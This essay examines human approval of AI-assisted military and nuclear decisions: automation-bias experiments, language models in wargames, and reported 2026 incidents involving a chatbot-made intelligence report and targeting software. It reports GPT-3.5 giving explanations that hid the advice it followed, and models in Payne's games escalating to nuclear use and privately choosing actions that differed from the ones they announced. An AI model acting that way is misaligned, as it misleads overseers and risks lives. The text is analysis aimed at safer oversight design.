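Two-thirds of participants in the simulation launch nuclear weapons, even after a warning that the alarm might be false, according to notes on an interview with Weiner by Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*. Kütt had earlier made a stronger claim, that the great majority of participants so far had picked one of the three options. A journalist who tried the simulation, in ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, rejected all three and ordered an attack on Russia's remaining arsenal, but only once missiles had landed and staff had confirmed that the incoming attack was real. Players could therefore delay retaliation, but they had to think of doing so themselves.

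According to Princeton SGS's summary, Weiner and Kütt conclude that a president might not weigh costs and benefits in the way American nuclear policy assumes. The launch figures alone do not establish this, because a player might have weighed them and still believed in retaliation. The figures also do not isolate the effect of time pressure, because players also faced a limited menu of options and an insistent adviser. Transcripts of the players' words and of interviews afterwards are better evidence of how they reasoned. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited these in a data archive.

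In a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, Weiner tested how the list of options affects the decision to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch" than when it contained only attacks. Some who would otherwise have chosen the attack with the fewest casualties chose not to launch. Participants shown only attacks were also free to refuse, but apparently this did not occur to some of them.

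Adding a more destructive option can increase support for a nuclear strike. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) asked 2,957 American adults to choose between continuing a ground war against Iran and ending it with a nuclear strike. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill 2 million. Later, everyone considered both strikes alongside the ground war. According to Scientific American, support for the smaller strike then rose, including among people who had rejected a nuclear strike when it was the only alternative to the ground war.

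The participants were members of the public who answered an online survey without time pressure. The results still matter for AI-assisted approval because software that lists recommended responses also determines which options the approver compares. It could make an attack more likely without stating anything false, by leaving out the option to wait or by placing a moderate strike next to an extreme one.

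### An AI adviser in Petrov's position

Another online experiment, for an undergraduate thesis, put 113 participants in a position like Petrov's. They faced five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, and had one minute and 45 seconds in each to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

All participants saw 25 warning indicators. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although the experimenter had prepared it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI was consistently reliable for one of these two groups but made one obvious mistake for the other. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked calm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

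| Group | Launched a first strike in the fifth crisis | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI with a clean record | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and the total of 113. Because the groups are small, the difference between the first two rows could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The AI seems to have had an effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. Even among the people who trusted the AI most, a majority did not launch.

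Four correct assessments are also a weak reason to trust a program, because one that guessed at random between "launch" and "no launch" would get four in a row right once in 16 attempts on average. Even if the advice had been accurate, it would have been a poor basis for a strike, since 67 per cent is far below the illustrative nuclear threshold of 99.9 per cent.

The experiment had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring to any confident adviser, not just to a machine. About two-thirds of them reported no significant relevant expertise. Everyone had the same time limit, so the results do not show whether more time would have helped.

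### Changing one's mind when a machine disagrees

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The study measured reliance by how often they switched.

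People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore lead an officer who distrusts the system to trust it too much. But the researchers measured what people already knew and did not train them, so the pattern may partly reflect other differences between the groups. The participants were also civilians who faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

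In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants watched a rapid series of images marked as enemy combatants or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it from memory, and heard whether a robot agreed. They could change their identification before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, but its answers were in fact random.

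When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers in most cases, and in about two-thirds of cases in the larger of the two experiments. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent after it. A physical robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only slightly more than the least humanlike one.

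Participants could reasonably have changed their minds if the machine had been as accurate as they were. Suppose a person and a machine are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The person is right and the machine wrong in 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent, of cases, and the reverse is equally common, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the machine's answers are random, a disagreement gives no evidence about who is right. The person is still right 70 per cent of the time and will do worse on average by switching. The participants' mistake was to assume, without evidence, that an untested machine was accurate.

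An officer who does not know a system's error rate is in the same position as the participants. The simulation otherwise did not closely resemble a real engagement, because participants could check the robot's answer only against their fading memory of an image, whereas a radar operator can look at the track again.

### Three errors that studies often merge

Automation bias covers two different mistakes, and both differ from distrust of a machine that is right:

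- *Accepting wrong advice* means acting on an output that other available evidence contradicts.
- *Missing what the machine did not flag* means taking silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, as may have happened at Port Shuaiba.
- *Rejecting correct advice* means dismissing a true warning.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges during a simulated flying task. Some also had an automated monitor that alerted them to events needing attention. When the monitor missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the monitor gave a wrong prompt that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

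Professional pilots made the same kinds of error in a flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1998), *Automation Bias*. A warning message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal, and the pilots who received the message shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one supporting sign of fire that had never appeared, much as the Vincennes crew remembered a descent that had not happened. Approvers' later accounts of what evidence they checked may therefore be unreliable.

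Medical evidence suggests that experience reduces the effect of wrong advice but does not remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with category ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the radiologists could check the suggestion, because they had the scan in front of them throughout.

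Biased advice can also affect people's decisions after it stops. In one of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. They also applied the bias to ambiguous images that had no correct answer. One explanation is that they had adopted the AI's criterion. A crew that trains with a flawed system may therefore repeat its errors even when the system is off, and so may not be an independent check on it.

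Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. This complicates the encouraging result from the Petrov-style experiment, in which people who had seen the AI fail once were no more likely to launch than people without an AI. The AI was wrong in the fifth crisis, so the experiment could not show whether the same people would also have dismissed a correct warning.

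The same person can trust AI advice too much in some cases and too little in others. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report that participants in a simulated nuclear crisis at a European Leadership Network workshop tended to trust AI outputs that supported their existing views and dismiss those that contradicted them. The workshop was a discussion exercise without a control group, so it suggests this pattern but cannot measure it. If the pattern is real, AI advice would do least to correct the officers who are most sure of their views.

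People may also describe their reliance inaccurately. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. When they agreed with the robot, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Those explanations may be sincere, but the reversals in Holbrook's experiments show why designers should measure reliance by counting changed decisions rather than by asking people.

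### What happens when people have less time

None of these studies of machine advice compared people who had more time with people who had less, so they cannot show that time pressure makes the errors worse. No published military experiment appears to have varied the deadline for officers using AI advice. The closest recent evidence comes from medicine.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts worked with and without AI advice, and with and without time pressure. The AI improved their overall performance, but they also abandoned initially correct estimates after wrong advice, at a rate of 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them more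 severe, because hurried experts relied more on the wrong advice and performed worse.

A companion paper by the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), looked at cases where the AI repeated an expert's mistake. This false agreement encouraged the experts to stick with a wrong estimate, but time pressure appeared to weaken the effect. The study had 28 participants, so either result could change in a larger one. The experts also judged images one at a time in an online experiment, without a threat approaching or a superior waiting for an answer.

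An older laboratory study, Rieger and Manzey's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022), is closer to a sentry's task. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each. In one experiment, they saw the automated advice before inspecting the image, and having less time harmed performance with or without the aid. In another, they saw the advice after inspecting the image, and having less time harmed performance only for people without the aid. People working with the aid still mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

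The better evidence on people failing to notice what a machine did not flag concerns workload rather than time pressure. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people three simulated flight tasks at once, one of which was to watch an automated engine monitor for failures. People whose monitor had constant reliability detected about 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose monitor varied in reliability detected about 82 per cent. When watching the monitor was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures. A busy commander is often short of time as well, but workload and time pressure can have separate effects. An officer who has ten minutes but must follow three radio circuits may miss more than one who has two minutes and a single screen.

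A small and mixed body of evidence links time pressure to heavier reliance on wrong advice. Studies have shown that people miss more events under higher workload, but not that deadlines alone have this effect. The evidence reviewed here does not show that hurried people reject more correct advice. Earlier laboratory work suggested instead that they rely on an aid more, which would help whenever the aid is right. A shorter deadline is most dangerous when a usually accurate system has just failed, because greater reliance does the most harm then.

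### What language models do in simulated crises

In most of these experiments, the "AI" gave a fixed answer that the researchers had chosen. The Petrov-style experiment also tested two real language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the participants' role. Without AI advice, neither model launched in any of its ten runs of the fifth crisis. After receiving advice from the supposedly reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice in its explanation and described the calm indicators as high-risk. A second model used to check the first may therefore repeat the first model's error and present it as an independent reading of the data.

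In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with experts. They divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, first on whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon and then on how to respond after it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up.

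The teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. Although GPT-3.5 was closest to the experts overall, it was more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. In the opening move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not consistently more aggressive.

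Telling human teams that the new weapon was highly accurate or inaccurate had no detectable effect on the rules they recommended for using it. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, system designers should not assume that printing an accuracy figure beside a recommendation will change what people decide.

GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire when the briefing listed the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation as well as protecting American personnel and limiting damage to the ships. Asking a model to write out a discussion between team members, instead of just the team's decision, also changed how aggressive the result was. The simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and making every member a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. Such a model would probably not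 produce disagreement among simulated advisers, even if a commander asked for it.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, three of them between copies of the same model. Each turn, both sides first assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

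Every game included nuclear threats or displays, and most included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Results also changed sharply between games with and without a deadline, as the record of games between different models shows:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
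| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war once, and Claude never reached it.

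A deadline in the game was a fixed number of turns, after which the result was final. The models did not have less time to think in each turn, so these results are not evidence that they panic under time pressure. A losing model had a reason to gamble before the last turn, because it would have no later turn in which to recover or suffer the consequences. A human player who cared only about winning might do the same.

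The rules and prompts could explain other results as well. Payne gave one of the rival states a risk-tolerant leadership style, which may account for some of the recklessness. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the two. He argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline mattered. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but each model played only four to eight games in each condition. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would test it.

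The models in Payne's games also made decisions themselves, whereas an AI adviser would give its recommendation to a person who could refuse it. Neither study shows what officers would do with such advice. Both show that the wording of a task can change what a model recommends, and this problem would also arise in a headquarters. If staff told the model to "prevent the loss of the missile force" instead of "establish whether the attack is real", the officer reading its recommendation might never see the instruction that shaped it.

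## AI-assisted intelligence that misled those approving action

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. They were acting on an intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst had used AI to prepare it and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

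CNN published the story on 18 September 2026 as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It relies on unnamed sources. Four described the move to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for an official investigation, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

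### How the error reached the commanders

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts the events as CNN reported them. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied information about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

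CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference between the two may matter little, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* called the government's internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

In the table, the second column follows CNN's account and the other two are inferences from it.

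| Stage | What happened | What later readers probably could not see | Where someone could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The chatbot merged the manifest information with other intelligence | Which facts came from the manifest and which the chatbot inferred | The analyst could have reread the manifest information and asked a specialist in nuclear equipment |
| Formatting | AI turned the finding into a standard report | That a chatbot had identified the cargo | A second analyst could have compared the report with its sources |
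| Circulation | The report went out across the military | Whether anyone except the analyst had read the evidence | Recipients could have asked the command in Hawaii what it knew |
| Preparation | Aircraft took off and a boarding party got ready | – | Officials examined the report and found the error |

The link between each claim and its source was therefore probably lost first, followed by the fact that software had interpreted the sources. The second loss can greatly change how convincing a report seems. As an invented example, suppose that 1 ship in 10,000 carries such components, and that the chatbot flags 90 per cent of those ships and 1 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a flagged ship has about a 0.9 per cent chance of carrying them. If a reader instead attributes the finding to an expert who detects just as many real cases but wrongly flags only 1 harmless ship in 10,000,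 the reader would put the probability at about 47 per cent, even though the reformatting added no evidence.

The report's use of both open sources and intercepts could also have misled readers. Two kinds of source can look like independent confirmation, but one chatbot had interpreted both.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented an item that was not in the manifest or mistook a real item, such as an industrial pump, for a weapons component. Anyone who compared the report with the manifest would have caught an invented item, but only someone who knew the equipment could have caught a misclassified one.

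### Why the late check worked

Nobody has explained publicly what made officials look again, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that CNN's report does not show exactly how they discovered the error. The circumstances helped, because a ship moves slowly, aircraft on their way to it can turn back, and officials could still find out how the analyst had produced the report. A president deciding whether to launch before enemy warheads land would have at most the last of these advantages.

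The check may also have depended on luck. According to Hindustan Times, officials familiar with the systems said there is no single standard for checking AI-generated information. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that one of CNN's sources said this was not the only such error since the tools began to spread through the government. Some senior intelligence officials also said that AI had pressured analysts to produce and share reports faster. A check that depends on someone becoming suspicious will catch some of these errors, but the share is unknown.

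One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", though that is one person's judgement. The Chinese crew might have let the Americans search the ship, and Beijing might only have protested. But by the time a search revealed the mistake, armed Americans would already have been on a Chinese ship.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

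This was a planned strike on a building in the opening attack of the war, so nobody had to decide within minutes whether a threat was real. Approval still depended on intelligence that other people and systems had processed.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, without evidence. According to WBOI, NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. The best-supported explanation is outdated data. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites people briefed on the preliminary findings, who told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information. Nobody had updated that information to show the school.

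Two further reports suggest that someone in the military had better information. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), CNN reported that commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that one of the targets was a school. If either report is right, the information existed, but either it did not reach the person approving the strike or that person did not act on it.

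The Pentagon's full findings might settle this. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released it and planned to wait until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing.

### What part Maven played

The Maven Smart System is command and targeting software built by Palantir, an American data company. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, during the war and helped to generate and prioritise targets. Sources told CNN that AI tools such as Claude sifted satellite data, intercepts and other material to flag possible targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). At the start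 of the war, the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using Claude (CBS News, *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*).

It remains unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, calculated its coordinates or only displayed an entry that people had put on a list. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead.

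These accounts partly overlap, because relying too much on software is also a human error, but they call for different fixes. A mistake that lay only in the database would have appeared in any target list drawn from it, with or without Maven. If officers skipped a check because Maven had already processed the target, correcting the database would fix this error but leave them just as likely to miss the next one.

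Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation, according to Keating, who cites Bloomberg. This could help if Maven can access a newer record, but if it only rereads the same outdated entry, it will reach the same conclusion. The upgrade does not establish that Maven caused the strike, since a company might add such a check after any error in the data its software uses.

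### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and software generated hundreds of the coordinates, according to a Washington Post report that Livingstone cites. At that volume, even a very low error rate is dangerous. If each target had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a school or something equally wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error among 1,000 targets would be 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For a 95 per cent chance of no errors, the rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

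If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a target with recent imagery, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Staff can manage this for fixed sites in a planned campaign because they can start weeks ahead, but one officer who receives the whole list the night before cannot.

The military may also have been short of people to do this work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also called targeting a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Software that multiplies the number of targets worsens such a shortage unless it also saves time on verification.

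Adding reviewers helps only if one of them is responsible for checking the facts. Under British targeting doctrine, as Summers describes it, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Both start from a description of the target. If that description is ten years old and leaves out a school, both advisers can do their jobs well and still support the strike.

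### Lavender and approval in seconds

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The best-known claims that approval has become a formality are about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups.

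In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man. Keating cites the magazine's findings that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

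The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules.

The military's reply describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did, so the rules could have required an independent check that nobody carried out. Records of how long each approval took and what the officer opened before giving it would be much better evidence than either account, but none are public.

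If the officers' account is accurate, the check could have caught few errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that 5 of those 100 are women while everyone else on the list is a man. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the list in about five and a half hours. Rejecting the women leaves 995 targets, of whom 95 are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10 per cent to about 9.5. Spending ten minutes on each name would not lower the rate further if the officer still checked only whether the target was a man.

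### When a machine's inference looks like checked work

Unlike the officers who described Lavender, the officials who received the report on the Chinese ship apparently did not know that they were approving a machine's choices. This distinguishes their case from older failures. In June 1980 the false missile counts looked wrong, Petrov knew that his warning came from a new computer, and anyone on the Vincennes who doubted the reported altitude could have checked a console.

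Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who had both the manifest information and the chatbot's answer. It fits the commanders less well, because they believed they were relying on a colleague. In experiments on automation bias, participants are told that advice comes from a machine, so the results do not show how people behave when they do not know a machine was involved. Teaching commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them unless they had become equally sceptical of every report.

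Bad intelligence reports predate chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been officers who do not explain, or even ask, where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on.

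A well-written report used to be weak evidence of careful work, because someone had to read the material to write it up, and a confused analyst often wrote a confused report. A language model can write up a false finding as fluently as a true one, so a commander can no longer infer from a well-written report that anyone has read the sources. Labelling the report as AI-written would keep the commander from assuming this, but someone would still need to read the sources.

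## Deciding what a person must approve and what happens without approval

Officials could still call off the boarding of the Chinese ship with aircraft already in the air. The crew of a missile battery has no such chance once an interceptor leaves the launcher, so the same approval step cannot serve both. Whoever designs the step has to make six choices:

1. Which responses need a person's approval each time?
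2. Which may run automatically, and within what limits on the kind of target, the area, the number of shots and the hour at which permission expires?
3. Who holds the authority, and who takes over if that person is out of reach?
4. Must a second person agree?
5. Who may refuse, and does a refusal stop the response or only pass the question to someone else?
6. What is the *default*, meaning what happens if no one approves or refuses before the time runs out?

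The order of the questions matters because early answers limit later ones. For instance, if a weapon fires automatically, a second person can approve switching it on but not each shot.

### Approval, veto and pre-delegation

A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each response, and "on the loop" if the response goes ahead unless a person vetoes it. *Pre-delegation* gives a subordinate or a system authority in advance to respond under stated conditions. It needs no human time when the warning arrives, because people have already decided when to respond.

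Suppose a command receives 1,000 alarms, 100 of them real. The officer on duty judges 60 per cent of the alarms in time and is right in 95 per cent of those cases. Pre-delegation in this example means that an alarm alone is enough to authorise firing.

| Arrangement | Human time needed during the alarm | Real threats missed | False alarms fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval each time | Enough to judge, or nothing happens | 43 | 27 |
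| Veto | Enough to judge, or the weapon fires | 3 | 387 |
| Pre-delegation | None | 0 | 900 |

A slow officer causes misses if the system needs approval to fire, and wrongful shots if it fires unless vetoed. If the officer always had enough time, both arrangements would result in 5 misses and 45 wrongful shots. That assumes people judge equally well in both roles, which is doubtful because people who only monitor a reliable machine tend to overlook its failures when they are busy.

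The best arrangement depends on how bad each error is. If missing a missile is 99 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, a veto is best, with a total loss of 684, compared with 900 for pre-delegation and 4,284 for approval. If the target is an unidentified aircraft and the two errors are equally bad, approval is by far the best, with a total loss of 70, compared with 390 for a veto and 900 for pre-delegation.

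Better conditions can greatly improve pre-delegation. If they screened out 80 per cent of the false alarms and only 2 per cent of the real threats, the loss in the interceptor case would fall to 378, with no demand on the officer. Much therefore depends on who writes the conditions and whether they suit the traffic the weapon will encounter. For example, the Patriot criteria that matched a British Tornado in 2003 were too broad for the air traffic over Kuwait.

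### What happens when time runs out

The default should be based on the evidence available at the deadline. In this example, an alarm that nobody has assessed has a 10 per cent chance of being real. That is above the illustrative 1 per cent threshold for firing an interceptor but well below the 50 per cent threshold for firing at an aircraft, so the crew should fire the interceptor but not fire at the aircraft.

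An opponent who learns the default can exploit it. If a battery holds fire until a person approves, the opponent has a reason to jam its communications. The opponent can also use cheap decoys to empty the launchers of a battery that fires unless a person refuses. Commanders can partly protect themselves by varying the limits and by keeping a small reserve of interceptors that can be fired only with approval.

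A written default also has to match what the equipment allows. The Iranian operator who shot down flight 752 was not supposed to fire without approval, but his launcher let him. A lock would have enforced the rule, but it would also have left the battery defenceless if a real attack had cut its communications. A lock therefore needs a narrow exception, perhaps for a weapon heading for the battery itself.

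### Second signatures and refusals

Requiring a second person to approve reduces wrongful responses but increases missed threats. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly approve 20 per cent of false alarms and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of real threats. If both must agree and their mistakes are independent, they approve 4 per cent of false alarms and refuse 19 per cent of real threats. If either can approve alone, the figures are 36 per cent and 1 per cent. If they read the same summary and make the same mistakes, the figures stay at 20 and 10 per cent, and the second approval only adds delay.

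The two-person rule in American launch crews does not check whether a warning is accurate, and the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in *The President and the Bomb* (2018) that the defence secretary should certify that an order is valid and the attorney general that it is lawful. They intended this mainly for cases in which a president wants to use nuclear weapons first, when there is usually time to reach both officials. With seven minutes left, requiring two more people on the line could easily prevent any launch.

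A second person checking a warning is more useful if they see different data and can insist on a recheck. The procedure also needs to define what happens when someone refuses. If the system passes the question to the next officer until someone agrees, adding officers makes approval more likely, as it does when either of two people can approve.

### Four responses

The table applies these choices to four cases. It is a recommendation and does not describe any country's present practice.

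| Response | Arrangement | Who holds authority | Second person | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor fired at a missile | Automatic within limits, with a crew able to stop it | The air-defence commander, who sets the limits | Agrees before the crew enables automatic fire | Fire inside the limits, hold outside them |
| Missile fired at an aircraft | Approval each time | The ship's captain or battery commander | Checks separate data and can force a recheck | Hold, except under a written self-defence rule |
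| Cyber counter-measure | Automatic on one's own network, approval for anyone else's | The network's defender at home, a senior commander outside it | Confirms whose computer the target is | Isolate the affected machines and do not strike back |
| Nuclear retaliation | Approval each time | The president or lawful successor | Reports from separate sensors and can advise waiting | No launch, while forces and leaders take cover |

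For interceptors, the risky step is changing the mode, as it was in the Patriot shootdown of April 2003, so the second person listed in the table approves that change.

The self-defence rule for aircraft is the hardest to write. A rule based on distance alone would have allowed USS Stark to fire in time, but it would also have allowed USS Vincennes to shoot down the approaching airliner. The rule should require something an airliner does not do, such as pointing a missile-guidance radar at the ship. A careful attacker can avoid giving that sign, so the captain still has to accept that the rule will miss some attacks.

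A cyber attack may call for a response before the defender knows who launched it. Cutting an infected machine off the network takes a second and is easy to reverse, though it can be harmful if the machine runs a radar. Hitting back requires knowing who owns the computer the attack came from, and attackers commonly work through machines they have hijacked. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could counter-attack automatically. He worried that an attacker could disguise the source and cause the US to retaliate against a hospital in another country. Nobody has officially confirmed the program, but any automatic counter-attack would have the same problem.

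### Steps that a commander can undo

Few warnings require an immediate choice between firing and doing nothing. Commanders can send people to shelters, disperse aircraft or raise the alert, then reverse the step if the warning proves false. If an unnecessary trip to the shelter does a thousandth of the harm of staying outside during a real attack, sheltering makes sense once the probability of attack reaches about 0.1 per cent, so a single unconfirmed warning is enough. Repeated false alarms still do harm, because people begin to ignore the siren.

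Alerting nuclear forces carries a different risk, because the opponent may see the alert and take its own next false alarm more seriously. The precaution can therefore give one side more time to decide but leave the other with less. If the alert raises the opponent's estimate of the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a single false warning from the example sensor used earlier would look 91 per cent likely to be real, up from 9 per cent.

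This nearly happened in November 1983, during the NATO nuclear exercise Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the officers involved had acted correctly, but on instinct and without guidance. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, so the episode is better evidence that one side's alert can lead the other to raise its own than that war was close.

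A planner can rank such steps by what the other side would see. Quietly sheltering soldiers or moving a leader to a bunker does little to alarm an opponent, whereas bombers taking off can look like the start of an attack. Some steps also need an end time, so that a force does not remain on alert because nobody ordered it to stand down.

### Forces that can wait

Submarines at sea, mobile missiles and command posts that survive an attack reduce the need to decide whether to respond on the basis of a warning alone, because a country that can still respond after an attack loses less by waiting.

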